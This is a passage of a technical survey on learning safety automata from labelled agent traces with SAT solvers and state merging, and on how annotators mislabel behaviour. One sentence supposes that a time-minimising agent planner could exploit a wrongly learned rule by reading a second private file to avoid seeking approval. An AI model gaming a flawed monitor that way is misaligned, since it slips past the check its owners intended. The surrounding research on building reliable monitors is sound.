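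With these clauses, two colours are no longer enough for the office sample, because *r* and *s* would both have to loop on the only live state and the automaton would accept *rs*. With three colours the formula is satisfiable, and its solutions are the twelve three-state safety automata from the previous section. The solver returns one of them, which may not be the intended one because the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

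To learn a safety automaton, state merging needed extra "safe" labels on the prefixes of safe traces. The SAT solver can derive these labels, because the self-loops on the violated state make every continuation of an unsafe trace unsafe. Adding them to the tree beforehand still helps. Once the root is labelled "safe", the nodes for the empty trace, *r* and *rs* form a clique, so the search can start at three states and succeed at the first attempt.

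### Breadth-first numbering

The formula has many solutions for each automaton that fits because the colours are interchangeable. Renumbering the states gives another solution, and $n$ states can be numbered in $n!$ ways, or about 3.6 million for ten states. If no automaton of a given size fits, the solver may have to refute each candidate once for every numbering. Heule and Verwer reduce this duplication by fixing the colours of the $k$ nodes in a clique, which leaves $(n-k)!$ numberings.

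*Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification* (Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto, 2016) allows only one numbering of each automaton's states. The start state is number 1. A breadth-first search follows the transitions from state 1 in alphabetical order, then those from state 2, and so on, giving each new state the next free number. In the office automaton, clear is 1, pending is 2 and violated is 3.

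To express this in clauses, they define the parent of state $j$ as the lowest-numbered state with a transition to $j$, and write $p_{j,i}$ if that state is $i$. Every state except the first needs a parent with a lower number. Parents must also appear in the same order as their children:

$$p_{j,i} \Rightarrow \neg p_{j+1,k} \quad \text{for } k < i .$$

If two consecutive states have the same parent, the one that the parent reaches by the alphabetically earlier symbol comes first.

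This numbering can clash with the safety clauses, which give the highest number to violated. If the office also forbade deleting files (*d*) at any time, breadth-first search would reach violated by *d* before it reached pending by *r*, and violated would be number 2. Dell'Erba and colleagues met a similar clash and dropped some of the numbering constraints for the violated state. Another solution is to leave its number open and require only

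$$z_i \lor z_j \ \text{ for } i < j, \qquad z_i \lor y_{e,i,i} \ \text{ for every } i \text{ and } e .$$

At most one state can then reject, and whichever it is, nothing leads out of it.

Ulyantsev and colleagues compared their numbering with the clique method and a depth-first numbering. They used random automata over two symbols, with 50 labelled strings per state, 100 problems of each size and a one-hour limit per problem. The table gives mean times in seconds, with "timeout" where fewer than half of the problems finished.

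| States | Breadth-first | Depth-first | Clique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.3 | 80.1 | 158.2 |
| 13 | 196.3 | 200.5 | 1,146.3 |
| 14 | 254.4 | 301.1 | timeout |
| 19 | 778.9 | 2,294.1 | timeout |
| 20 | 903.1 | timeout | timeout |

At 10 states, breadth-first numbering halves the time. At 20 states, it is the only method of the three that still solves most problems. It also works when some labels may be wrong, unlike the clique method, which requires certainty about which nodes conflict.

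A unique numbering also makes it practical to list all the minimal automata. After each solution, the program adds a clause that forbids that set of transitions and runs the solver again, until no solution is left. Transitions that no trace in the sample uses can lead to any state, which would inflate the list, so Ulyantsev and colleagues turn them into loops. For the office sample, this reduces the twelve safety automata to four.

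The free Python package *dfa-identify*, available on PyPI, offers both the clique method and breadth-first numbering, and returns either one minimal DFA or all of them. It can also list the DFAs with the most loops first. This ordering would put the intended rule first among the four office automata, because in its automaton every symbol loops wherever the labels allow it. The ordering suits rules in which most events are irrelevant most of the time.

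### Merging first: the StaMinA competition

A prefix tree built from a large log can produce more clauses than a SAT solver can handle. Heule and Verwer ran into this problem in StaMinA, a competition for learning models of software. The organisers generated 100 random automata with about 50 states each, over alphabets of 2 to 50 symbols, and gave contestants either all the training traces or a sample of 50%, 25% or 12.5% of them. Encoding the whole prefix tree would have required hundreds of millions of clauses, while solvers of the time could handle a few million.

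Their program, DFASAT, therefore starts with state merging. It merges until fewer than 1,000 of the nodes on positive traces remain outside the settled part of the automaton, then uses the solver to find the smallest way to complete it. Early merges have the most labels to support them, and the exact search takes over when few labels are left to support further merges. The resulting automaton is the smallest only among those that contain the merges already made.

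DFASAT also differs from EDSM in other ways. It scores a merge by how many states on positive traces it combines, and it forbids merges that would give a settled state a new symbol on a positive trace. It also multiplies the scores by random numbers and repeats the procedure to collect about 100 small automata. It then combines their outputs to classify each trace, and in the competition it accepted a trace if at least 10% of the automata did.

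DFASAT won. The table shows accuracy in percent, calculated as the harmonic mean of the accuracy on positive and on negative test traces:

| Symbols | EDSM, all traces | DFASAT, all traces | EDSM, 12.5% of traces | DFASAT, 12.5% of traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | 99 | 66 | 75 |
| 5 | 97 | 99 | 52 | 59 |
| 10 | 93 | 99 | 50 | 86 |
| 50 | 81 | 99 | 52 | 95 |

The best-known result, the rise from 52% to 95% in the last row, came from combining SAT search with other components, and Heule and Verwer consider the interaction of all the components crucial. After the competition, they found that merging could continue down to about 300 nodes without measurably reducing accuracy. The gains were much smaller for sparse data over two or five symbols, and the office example has only three. One reason is that the new merge score relies on different states permitting different symbols, which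 is less informative when there are few symbols.

One of DFASAT's shortcuts would be risky for safety rules. Before calling the solver, it finds every transition from a settled state to a node that only negative traces reach, and redirects it to a rejecting state with no way out. In the office sample, *rr* is such a node, because the only trace that passes through it is the negative trace *rrs*. The shortcut would therefore make a second private read a violation, although the forbidden event is the message that follows. In StaMinA, negative traces were random deviations from correct behaviour, and most of them ended in a rejecting state with no way out. But a person who labels a whole recording "unsafe" has not marked the step at which it became unsafe.

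### DFAMiner's smaller starting structure

DFAMiner, a program by Dell'Erba and colleagues, makes the formula smaller without guessing which nodes to merge. Traces in a prefix tree share only their beginnings, but in DFAMiner's structure they can share endings too. The program merges two nodes if they have the same label, or both have none, and if every continuation in the sample has the same label after both. This gives the smallest automaton that stores exactly the sample, with nodes that are accepting, rejecting or unlabelled. In the office tree, *s* and *ras* become one node, as do *rs* and *rrs*, which leaves six nodes instead of eight.

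These merges leave every unlabelled trace without a label, unlike the merges in EDSM, which generalise. The solver can therefore still find the true minimum. The encoding has to change slightly to allow a node several colours, because traces that end in the same node may lead to different states of the final automaton. DFAMiner sorts the traces alphabetically and builds the smaller structure without storing the whole tree.

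On random problems with ten states, this reduces the average starting structure from 1,349 nodes to 461. DFAMiner solved these problems in about 17 seconds on average, compared with 51 seconds for DFA-Inductor, which uses breadth-first numbering on the ordinary tree. A variant of DFAMiner that builds separate structures for the positive and negative traces is about equally fast. With 13 states and a limit of 20 minutes, the two variants solved 97% and 99% of the problems, compared with 74% for DFA-Inductor. With 15 states they solved 34% and 37%, compared with 6%, and with 16 states no tool solved more than 5%. The difficulty grows so steeply with the number of states that making the search three times faster lets it handle only one or two more.

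These results are much worse than Ulyantsev and colleagues' timings would suggest. For 15 states, they reported a mean of 333 seconds with breadth-first numbering, whereas DFA-Inductor finished few problems of that size within 1,200 seconds. Both groups used two symbols and 50 strings per state, but their solvers, computers and random samples differed. For random automata, exact search seems dependable up to about 12 states, and beyond that success depends on the setup. Rules that people have in mind are probably less irregular than random automata, but neither group tested human labels.

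DFAMiner's structure can be much smaller than the prefix tree when the traces are regular, as they are in parity games. For games with five colours, Dell'Erba and colleagues generated about 10.4 million labelled sequences. The prefix tree for these sequences has 13.7 million nodes, while DFAMiner's structure has 850. The smallest safety automaton that fits all the labels has five states. At this size, generating the sequences was a bigger obstacle than finding the automaton.

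### Learning several small automata

If an owner has several rules in mind, a single automaton that enforces all of them has to track every combination of their states. Three independent rules with three live states each can require $3^3 = 27$ live states plus a violated state, and 28 states are too many for exact search in these experiments. Three separate automata, with one violated state each, have 12 states in total, and a monitor can run them side by side.

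Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations*, adapted the SAT encoding to learn such sets of automata. Every automaton must accept every safe trace, and at least one must reject each unsafe trace. For $K$ automata, where automaton $k$ has $n_k$ states and its own variables $x^k$ and $z^k$, the clauses for unsafe traces become

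$$\bigvee_{k=1}^{K} \ \bigwedge_{i=1}^{n_k} \left( x^k_{v,i} \Rightarrow \neg z^k_i \right) \quad \text{for every unsafe node } v .$$

In the paper's example, an agent has to visit coloured squares in an order that satisfies two separate rules. The single automaton for this task has nine states, while the paper's method finds a small automaton for each rule. These automata are arbitrary DFAs, but adding the safety clauses to each would make their combination a safety rule, because a trace that has broken one of the rules can never become safe again.

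"Smallest" is less clear when there are several automata, because two automata with three states each have the same total number of states as one with two and one with four. Lauffer and colleagues' method returns every combination of sizes in which no automaton can shrink unless another grows, which requires many calls to the solver. Within a ten-minute limit, it could learn two automata over four symbols from up to 190 traces, but four automata over two symbols from no more than 60.

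*Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* (Meng, An and colleagues, 2025) replaces the prefix tree in this method with a smaller structure, which merges only nodes that are not on unsafe traces. Two unsafe traces may break different rules, so the solver must be able to choose a rejecting automaton for each of them separately, which it cannot do if both traces end in the same node. When Meng and colleagues tried DFAMiner's structure unchanged, they got automata that disagreed with the labels. On one set of parity-game sequences, their own structure reduces 3.4 million nodes to 443,763, compared with 747 in DFAMiner's.

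Even this partial reduction made a large difference. On 1,090 problems with four symbols, the older tool found a set of three automata for only 129 and usually ran out of memory on the rest. The new tool solved all 1,090. Among problems that took both tools at least five seconds, it was 1.4 to 80 times faster.

Meng and colleagues also propose a simpler definition of "smallest" that doesn't require the user to choose the number of automata. Their method minimises the total number of states and breaks ties by choosing a larger number of automata of similar size. With ten symbols, it solved 783 of 1,210 problems within ten minutes, and each solved problem needed at most ten states in total. These problems were also artificial ordering tasks, so they provide little evidence about how well the method separates rules that people had in mind.

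A label of "unsafe" does not identify which rule the behaviour broke, so the solver may divide the unsafe traces among the automata differently from how the owner would. If annotators also recorded which rules each trace broke, each rule would have its own labels, and the solver could learn the rules one at a time with the ordinary encoding.

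## What kinds of mistakes and disagreements do human labels of behaviour contain?

People who label recordings of behaviour can click the wrong button, overlook a violation or misunderstand the rule. Two careful people can also give opposite labels because they have different rules in mind. All of these appear in the sample in the same way, as traces whose labels conflict with the intended rule. The cause matters because asking the same person again corrects a slip but not a misunderstanding. When annotators disagree about the rule itself, a trace may have no single correct label.

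### Random flips

A random flip is a label reversed by chance, independently of the trace and of the other labels. For example, an annotator might watch the office agent read a private file and send a message without approval, recognise the violation, and click "safe" by accident. In the random-flip model, every label is wrong with the same probability $\eta$, so the two-event trace *rs* is as likely to get a wrong label as a trace of forty events.

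Random flips are easy to simulate, because a program can compute the correct labels from a known automaton and reverse a chosen share of them. Most of the evidence about learning from wrong labels comes from experiments of this kind. Collecting several labels for each recording and taking the majority also removes most random flips. If eleven people label the same recording independently and each has a 20% chance of being wrong, the majority is right about 99% of the time.

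### How often people misjudge a trace

Measuring human error requires people to judge whether traces satisfy a rule when the right answer is known. The closest experiments used linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for rules about sequences, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) showed people a formula and a trace of five states, and asked whether the trace satisfied the formula. In most questions, each state was a panel of three coloured lights that could each be on or off.

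Three groups answered such questions: 57 students on a logic course (nine questions each), 29 researchers with some experience of LTL (four each), and 11 students from a later year (nine each, while thinking aloud). At least 82 of their 728 judgements (11%) were wrong. The error rate was about 12% in the first group, 3% among the researchers and 14% in the last group. These counts include only wrong answers that fit a specific misunderstanding, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. The first group read the traces as lines of text, and this notation confused 13 of them, so the later groups saw pictures.

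Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, put similar questions to more groups:

| Group | People | Wrong judgements of traces |
|---|---|---|
| Students on a course about self-programming agents, 2023 | 22 | 2 (1.9%) |
| Students on the same course, 2024 | 18 | 3 (2.8%) |
| Researchers at a symposium on temporal logic in AI | 24 | 6 (8.3%) |
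| Embedded-systems students before any lecture on LTL | 31 | 76 (27.2%) |
| Embedded-systems students after a lecture on LTL | 24 | 43 (19.9%) |

The groups did not all get the same questions, so small differences between their error rates mean little. But the gap between about 2% and 27% is too large to dismiss, and preparation probably explains much of it. The students with the fewest errors had attended lectures on the logic and done an earlier exercise, while many of the researchers completed the survey in a 15-minute slot at a conference.

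Error rates among people who label recordings could be lower or higher than these. They could be lower because some of the errors concern notation that an annotator would never see. In the first study, 40 of the 82 wrong answers came from the word "until". In LTL, "red until green" requires the green light to come on eventually, but many people accepted traces in which red stayed on forever. The owners intend this looser reading in the office rule, "no messages until approval", since an agent that reads a file and never obtains approval has not broken the rule. The rates could be higher because a log with hundreds of tool calls is much harder to survey than five states with three lights, and because every participant had the rule in front of them in writing.

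### Errors more common in one class

A single error rate is often the wrong way to describe labelling mistakes, because people may miss violations more often than they invent them. In the office, an annotator who expects the agent to behave well could easily see the approval in *rars*, overlook that the agent read a second file afterwards, and mark the trace safe.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found a strong bias of this kind in a related task. They gave 62 people formal specifications for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. For each specification, participants had to say whether every plan that met it would win, some plan that met it would lose, or no plan could meet it. Each person judged 30 specifications and earned a small bonus for every correct answer. On average they got 45% right, compared with about 33% for random guessing. They were right more than half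 the time when every plan that met the specification would win, but less than half the time when some plan would lose. Siu and colleagues suspect people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan.

That task is harder than labelling a recording because it concerns all possible plans, while a recording shows only one course of events. Siu and colleagues therefore also reanalysed the trace judgements from *Little Tricky Logic* and found a similar pattern. In one group, people did well on traces that satisfied the formula but were not significantly more often right than wrong on traces that violated it. I would not put too much weight on this reanalysis, because the mistake about "until" also makes people accept traces that violate the formula, so questions that expose this mistake would produce the same pattern even if nobody had a general inclination to say yes.

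The balance between the two errors matters more when violations are rare. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 recordings contain a violation, and annotators overlook 20% of the violations and wrongly flag 2% of the safe recordings. They then mark 59 recordings unsafe, and 19 of those labels, almost a third, are wrong. Only 10 of the 941 "safe" labels are wrong. Although 97% of all labels are correct, the few "unsafe" labels are far less reliable than the "safe" ones, and a state-merging algorithm has nothing to block a merge without them.

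### Violations overlooked in long traces

To see that a message breaks the office rule, an annotator has to remember that a private read is still waiting for approval. Suppose the annotator forgets this with probability $q$ at each event between the read and the message. After $k$ events, the probability of overlooking the violation is

$$1 - (1 - q)^k .$$

With $q = 0.02$, this is about 10% after five events and 64% after fifty. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a small lapse rate can make labels of long recordings unreliable. An annotator can also forget an approval and mark a safe trace unsafe. This seems less likely, since annotators tend to recheck a message that looks forbidden but not one that looks harmless.

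The error rate depends on the number and placement of violations in a recording as well as on its length. If a recording contains three separate violations and the annotator misses each one 30% of the time, independently of the others, the annotator will miss all three only about 3% of the time. The hardest recordings are those with a single violation that comes long after the event that made it a violation. All the traces in *Little Tricky Logic* had five states, so we cannot use its data to estimate how quickly human error grows with length.

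### Persistent errors

Some errors survive any number of repetitions. Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026), in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, define these errors for a language model that answers questions about whether a string belongs to a language. The paper introduces a learning algorithm called CAPAL. Let $\pi$ be the complete question, including the instructions and the string, and let $p^\star(\pi)$ be the probability that a single answer to it is correct. The question has a persistent error if

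$$p^\star(\pi) < \tfrac{1}{2} .$$

When each answer is more likely to be wrong than right, a majority vote converges on the wrong answer as the number of answers grows, by the law of large numbers. The result becomes more consistent but less accurate. For example, if each answer is right with probability 0.4, the majority of 3 answers is right 35% of the time, the majority of 11 is right 25% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

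To demonstrate persistent errors, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, whether binary strings represented numbers divisible by three. They sampled 30 answers per string. For several strings, more than half the answers were wrong, so a majority vote gave the wrong label. The experiment shows that a model can make persistent errors about an arithmetic property. It did not test people or safety rules, so it doesn't show how common such errors are among people.

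The nearest human counterpart is a misconception. Greenman and colleagues distinguish misconceptions from mistakes, which can come from tiredness or a slip of the hand. A person with a misconception has the wrong idea and will probably give the same wrong answer next time. In the office, an annotator who believes that one approval covers every later read will mark *rars* safe today and again next week.

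Asking other people helps only if they don't share the misconception. In *Little Tricky Logic*, about half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud misunderstood "until" in the way described above. A majority vote among those 11 would probably have given the wrong answer to any question that depended on this misunderstanding. Ambiguous labelling instructions could mislead a whole team of annotators in the same way.

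Confidence ratings may not reveal these errors either. Participants in Siu and colleagues' study were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, and the 13 who knew formal methods well were equally confident in both.

A pattern of related errors is more informative than a single error. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, describe an online tutor that designs wrong answer options to match known misconceptions. It explains the most probable misconception only after a learner has made at least five errors, because a single error might be a slip. About 254 users had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them wrongly, though this figure also covers questions about translating English into formulas. Someone who commissions labels could similarly include several recordings that test the same point, such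 as *rars* and *raras*, which an annotator with the right rule would label differently.

If each trace has only one label, nobody can tell from that label whether a mistake is a slip or a misconception. Chen and colleagues' algorithm has a similar restriction because it stores the first answer to each question and never repeats the question.

### Annotators with different rules

So far, a wrong label has meant one that departs from a single intended rule. Now suppose three employees label the office recordings without first agreeing on a rule. Ana requires a new approval after every private read, Ben thinks the first approval covers everything after it, and Carla accepts an approval that arrives after the message.

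| Trace | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ras* | safe | safe | safe |
| *rars* | unsafe | safe | unsafe |
| *rsa* | unsafe | unsafe | safe |

None of them has made a mistake by their own standard. More labels would show how many employees hold each view, but not which view is correct, because the owners have yet to decide that. No safety automaton can express Carla's rule, because her rule allows a violation to be excused afterwards.

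Some disagreements come from wording. When Greenman and colleagues asked students to turn English sentences into formulas, some read "Blue will turn on" as "blue is on now or later", and others as "blue is off now and comes on later". Both readings are reasonable, so the researchers counted such answers separately from other errors. The first group of students gave 18 of them. After the researchers reworded the questions, the next group gave one and the last group gave none, which suggests that clearer instructions can remove some disagreement before anyone labels a recording.

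Labels can also conflict because the event abstraction omits details that the annotators saw. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a car that leaves its lane, which may be acceptable at low speed to avoid an obstacle but unacceptable at high speed on a clear road. If the trace records only that the car left its lane, two recordings with the same trace can correctly get opposite labels. Likewise, an annotator who reads the agent's messages may mark one *rs* recording safe because the message only ordered printer paper, and another unsafe because the message quoted the private file. Adding a symbol that distinguishes the two kinds of message will resolve this conflict, whereas collecting more labels will not.

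### Labelled recordings of AI agents

Public datasets of agent behaviour usually contain one verdict per record. *R-Judge* (2024), a benchmark of interactions between users, agents and their environments, labels each record "safe" or "unsafe" and includes a written risk description. Trained annotators assigned the labels and cross-checked them "to ensure unambiguity". According to *DRAFT* (2026), which trains models to judge agents' safety, the datasets it studies share this basic format, although the risk description is sometimes missing.

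Ambiguous cases may also disappear at a later stage. *StepGuard* (2026) tests models that check an agent's actions before they run. For part of its test data, it leaves out cases marked "controversial or potentially unsafe" and keeps only clear ones. This makes sense for scoring a classifier, since a disputed case has no agreed answer. But error rates on the remaining cases are a poor guide to a new labelling project, where annotators will see disputed cases too.

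To report how well annotators agree, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} .$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if they labelled independently but each kept their own overall proportion of each label. The correction is important for safety labels because two annotators who each mark a random 5% of recordings unsafe agree on 90.5% of them, but their kappa is 0.

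The LTL studies suggest how much work high agreement takes. In *Little Tricky Logic*, two researchers sorted wrong formulas by type of error and reached a kappa of 0.91, after eight rounds of labelling separately and comparing notes, and 18 revisions of their written guide. In the later study, Greenman and colleagues reached 0.79 and 0.83 on two smaller sets of answers. These figures come from experts classifying formulas with a detailed guide, so they are not an estimate of how well people agree about unsafe behaviour.

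High agreement also doesn't mean the labels are correct. If everyone on a team mistakenly believes that one approval covers all later reads, they will mislabel *rars* and similar traces but still have a high kappa on them.

### Whole-trace labels and prefix labels

Even a correct label can leave out information the learner needs. For example, an "unsafe" label on *rrs* does not identify which of the three events broke the rule.

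For a safety rule, an annotator can label every prefix of a recording by marking the event at which the violation occurs. Prefixes that end before that event are safe, and the rest are unsafe. Twelve three-state safety automata fit the office sample, and six of them already treat a second private read as a violation. If the annotator marks the message *s* as the moment of violation in *rrs*, then *rr* is safe, and only the other six automata remain.

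Some existing labels come close to this. The labels in TS-Bench, one of the datasets *StepGuard* uses, record whether a proposed tool call would introduce a risk, given the interaction so far. In *R-Judge*, the description of the risk may let a reader work out when the violation happened.

Low and colleagues tested how much the timing information matters. Their method, TraCeS, trains a neural network to work out which steps led to a violation when it sees only verdicts on whole or partial recordings. It gives each step $t$ a factor $\hat{P}_t$ between 0 and 1, and multiplies the factors to predict the probability that no violation has occurred by the end of step $T$:

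$$\hat{P}(\text{no violation by } T) = \prod_{t=0}^{T} \hat{P}_t .$$

Since no factor exceeds 1, extending a recording can never make it safer, which matches the definition of a safety rule. The network marks a step as responsible for a violation by giving it a small factor, and a simulated robot then learns to avoid such steps.

In the main experiments, a simulator produced the labels by adding up a hidden cost and declaring a violation when the total exceeded 25. With 1,000 recordings labelled every 20 steps, the robots' average cost stayed below this limit in all four tasks of one comparison. With labels only every 100 steps, Hopper and Walker2d exceeded it, with average costs of 26.3 and 28.0, while Ant did slightly better than with labels every 20 steps.

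Low and colleagues also tried a single verdict at the end of each recording, with 5,000 recordings instead of 1,000. Ant still stayed well below the limit, but HalfCheetah averaged 50.8, up from 21.3 with a verdict every 20 steps. Timing information helped more than extra recordings in some tasks and hardly mattered in others. But the comparison doesn't measure human effort. A verdict every 20 steps means 50 verdicts per 1,000-step recording, unless the annotator simply marks the moment of violation.

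### TraCeS with human and noisy labels

Low and colleagues also ran a small study with human labels, comparing TraCeS with an earlier method and a simpler baseline. An annotator watched recordings of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and marked a violation if the runner fell within 150 steps. The researchers trained each method three times, using 100 labelled recordings each time. The annotator then judged ten new recordings per run without knowing which method had produced them. The runner stayed upright in 67% of the recordings for TraCeS, 50% for the earlier method and 33% for the baseline.

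Each percentage is based on only 30 recordings, so the difference between 67% and 50% is five recordings. Low and colleagues call the feedback noisy but did not measure how often the annotator was wrong. A consistent mistake about what counts as a fall could have affected both training and evaluation without lowering the score. The study still shows that a learner can make some use of human verdicts on whole recordings.

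For the effect of wrong labels, they turned to artificial noise and reversed simulator labels at random. The table shows the average cost for each share of reversed labels, again with a limit of 25 and 1,000 labelled recordings:

| Task | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
| AntRun | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |

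Low and colleagues conclude that TraCeS is robust to moderate noise. That is fair for three of the tasks at up to 10% noise, but Hopper was over the limit at every noise level. Results also varied a lot between training runs, which probably explains why the costs do not rise steadily with noise. Part of the robustness came from more cautious behaviour, which lowered the reward. In AntRun, the robot's reward fell from 494 without noise to 310 at 20%.

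Random reversals of partial verdicts also differ from the errors of a person who marks the moment of violation. Random reversals can label a recording unsafe at step 40 and safe again at step 60. This is impossible under a safety rule, so at least one of the labels must be wrong. A person who marks the violation too late wrongly labels every prefix between the true moment and the marked one as safe, which produces no such contradiction.

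## What does a wrong label do to a learner that trusts every label?

RPNI, EDSM and the SAT search described so far return only automata that agree with every label. If one label is wrong, the intended automaton disagrees with it, so these methods cannot return that automaton, however many correct labels the sample contains. With random flips at rate $\eta$, a sample of $m$ labels has no mistakes with probability $(1-\eta)^m$. At an error rate of 1%, this is 37% for 100 labels and less than 1% for 500.

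The effect of a wrong label depends on whether it contradicts the other labels. If it does, no safety automaton fits the sample, and someone has to investigate. Otherwise, the learner returns an automaton for a rule other than the intended one, without warning.

### Errors that cause a contradiction

A sample contradicts itself if the same trace has both labels, for example because one annotator marked *rs* safe and another marked it unsafe. In the SAT encoding, the node for *rs* then has two clauses for every state $i$:

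$$x_{rs,i} \Rightarrow z_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_{rs,i} \Rightarrow \neg z_i .$$

No state can both accept and reject, so the node cannot have any colour. Another clause requires it to have one, so the formula is unsatisfiable at every size. A search that adds a state after each failure would never end. The algorithm of Ulyantsev and colleagues stops at a maximum size and returns nothing, and a user could easily wrongly conclude that the maximum was too low.

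Under a safety rule, labelling a trace unsafe and an extension of it safe is also a contradiction. Suppose *rs* is labelled unsafe and *rsa* is labelled safe. The safety clauses make every state except the violated state accept, so *rs* must have the violated state's colour. The violated state loops back to itself, so *rsa* must have the same colour. The "safe" label on *rsa* would then require the violated state to accept, which the clauses forbid. Adding states does not remove this contradiction either.

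Textbook state merging does not detect this contradiction unless the learner first labels every prefix of a safe trace "safe". Then *rs* has both labels before any merge, and someone has to decide which to keep. Huang and colleagues chose each prefix's label by majority vote when they compared RPNI with their own method on agents' logs. RPNI made the prefix tree smaller, but its alerts sometimes matched the neural network's less closely than the unmerged tree's did, notably on TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A vote removes the contradictions, but RPNI then treats the winning label as certain even when the majority was narrow.

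Only these two kinds of contradiction are possible, because without them the prefix tree fits the sample. A program can find every contradiction by going through the tree once, before it starts a search that might take hours.

A contradiction doesn't show which label is wrong. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (2023) presents an active learner based on SAT that narrows down the possibilities. When a wrong answer makes the formula unsatisfiable, the learner finds the assumptions responsible by extracting an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the clauses that can't all be true together. In an experiment on a standard test language, the learner needed more queries as the error rate rose.

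Labelling every prefix of a recording makes contradictions more likely. A single flipped label puts an "unsafe" verdict before a "safe" one, unless the flipped label was the last "safe" or the first "unsafe". Flipping either of those moves the violation by only one event, and the verdicts still look valid.

### Errors that leave no contradiction

The office sample marks *s*, *r* and *ras* safe, and *rs* and *rrs* unsafe. The table shows what happens if exactly one of these labels is wrong.

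| Wrong label | Rule in the smallest safety automata that fit |
|---|---|
| *s* unsafe | The agent may send nothing before it has obtained an approval. |
| *r* unsafe | None fits, because *ras* extends *r* and is safe. |
| *rs* safe | The agent may send after one private read, but a second read in a row is a violation. |
| *ras* unsafe | An approval after a private read changes nothing or is itself a violation. |
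| *rrs* safe | A second private read cancels the first. |

Only one of the five mistakes causes a contradiction. With each of the other four, the smallest safety automaton has three states, the same as with correct labels. An error can change the rule without enlarging the automaton, so a small automaton is no evidence that the labels were right.

An annotator might wrongly mark *ras* unsafe. Because *s* is safe and *rs* is unsafe, *r* must lead from clear to pending, and *s* from pending to violated. The correct label on *ras* would force *a* to lead from pending back to clear. The wrong label rules that out, because the agent may send from clear, so *a* either loops on pending or leads to violated. RPNI tests the merge that creates the loop and accepts it. If the engineer also makes the missing transition on *a* from clear a loop, the result is Schneider's original rule, under which an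 agent that has read a private file may never send again. Every approved message after a private read would raise a false alarm, and the owners would probably notice quickly.

Marking *rrs* safe instead is more dangerous. From pending, *r* must now lead to a state from which the agent may send, and clear is the only such state. Reads therefore alternate between pending and clear, and the agent may send after every second read. Twelve three-state automata fit the sample with correct labels, but only six fit it with this error. The sample therefore appears to narrow down the rule further, although none of the six is the intended one.

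The owners could also overlook this mistake for a long time, because missed violations don't interrupt anyone's work. In the report-delivery task from earlier, a planner can now get from pending to clear either by asking for approval or by reading a second private file. If approval takes longer, a planner that minimises time will read the second file.

A missed violation in a long recording can add many wrong labels to the tree. Suppose an agent breaks the rule at the fifth event of a 100-event recording, and the annotator marks the recording safe. A learner that labels every prefix of a safe trace "safe" will mislabel all 96 prefixes from the fifth event onwards. If another recording, correctly labelled "unsafe", ends at one of these prefixes, the conflict between the labels shows that there is an error.

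### When an error makes the automaton larger

If the wrong label on *rrs* stays and a correct label is added that marks *rrrrs* as unsafe, three states are no longer enough for full consistency, but four are. In all six automata that fit the wrong label, four reads lead back to clear, so they accept *rrrrs*.

A four-state automaton can fit the labels, but its rule is nothing like what the owners wanted. The second read leads to a new state from which the agent may send. A third read can lead back to clear, so that the count restarts every three reads and sending is forbidden after one, four or seven of them. Or it can lead to violated, so that the agent may not read three private files in a row.

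Three states would be enough again if the learner could ignore just one label, either *rrs* or *rrrrs*. Ignoring any other single label doesn't help. Ignoring *rrs* brings back the original twelve automata, including the intended one, while ignoring *rrrrs* brings back the six in which a second read cancels the first. Automata in both groups have three states and leave one label unexplained, so the learner can't tell from the sample which label is wrong.

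RPNI also returns four states here if it first labels the prefixes of safe traces. The node *rr* belongs in pending and should merge with *r*, but RPNI rejects that merge because it would combine *rrs*, now wrongly labelled "safe", with *rs*, which is unsafe. A correct label prevents *rr* from wrongly merging with the root, because folding in the rest of the branch would combine *rrrrs* with *s*. With both merges rejected, *rr* turns red and becomes an extra state. RPNI then merges *rrr* with the root and ends with the automaton that counts reads in threes.

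EDSM is just as strict about conflicts, and we can estimate how often this blocks correct merges. Suppose a correct merge compares $t$ separate pairs of labels, and each label is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the others. A pair still agrees if both labels are right or both are wrong, so the merge survives with probability

$$\left(1 - 2\eta(1-\eta)\right)^t .$$

A correct merge checked on ten pairs of labels passes 82% of the time when 1% of labels are wrong, and 14% of the time when 10% are. Price estimated that with clean labels, ten checks per merge were enough for a good chance of a perfect run, but at a 10% error rate the same ten checks reject most correct merges. EDSM is especially vulnerable because it ranks merges with many labels higher, and these are the most likely to include a wrong one.

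Wrong labels near the root of the prefix tree tend to do the most damage. Short continuations such as *s* are likely to have labels after many different histories, so the algorithm compares a wrong label there with many others. A long continuation may occur only once in the sample, and the algorithm often doesn't compare its label with any other until it has merged much of the tree.

The other reason is that a node near the root usually has a large branch below it. If the node turns red by mistake, the automaton contains two copies of what should be one state, and the labels in that branch no longer support the original copy. The learner then has less evidence for each copy's transitions, so further mistakes are more likely and the automaton can grow by much more than one state.

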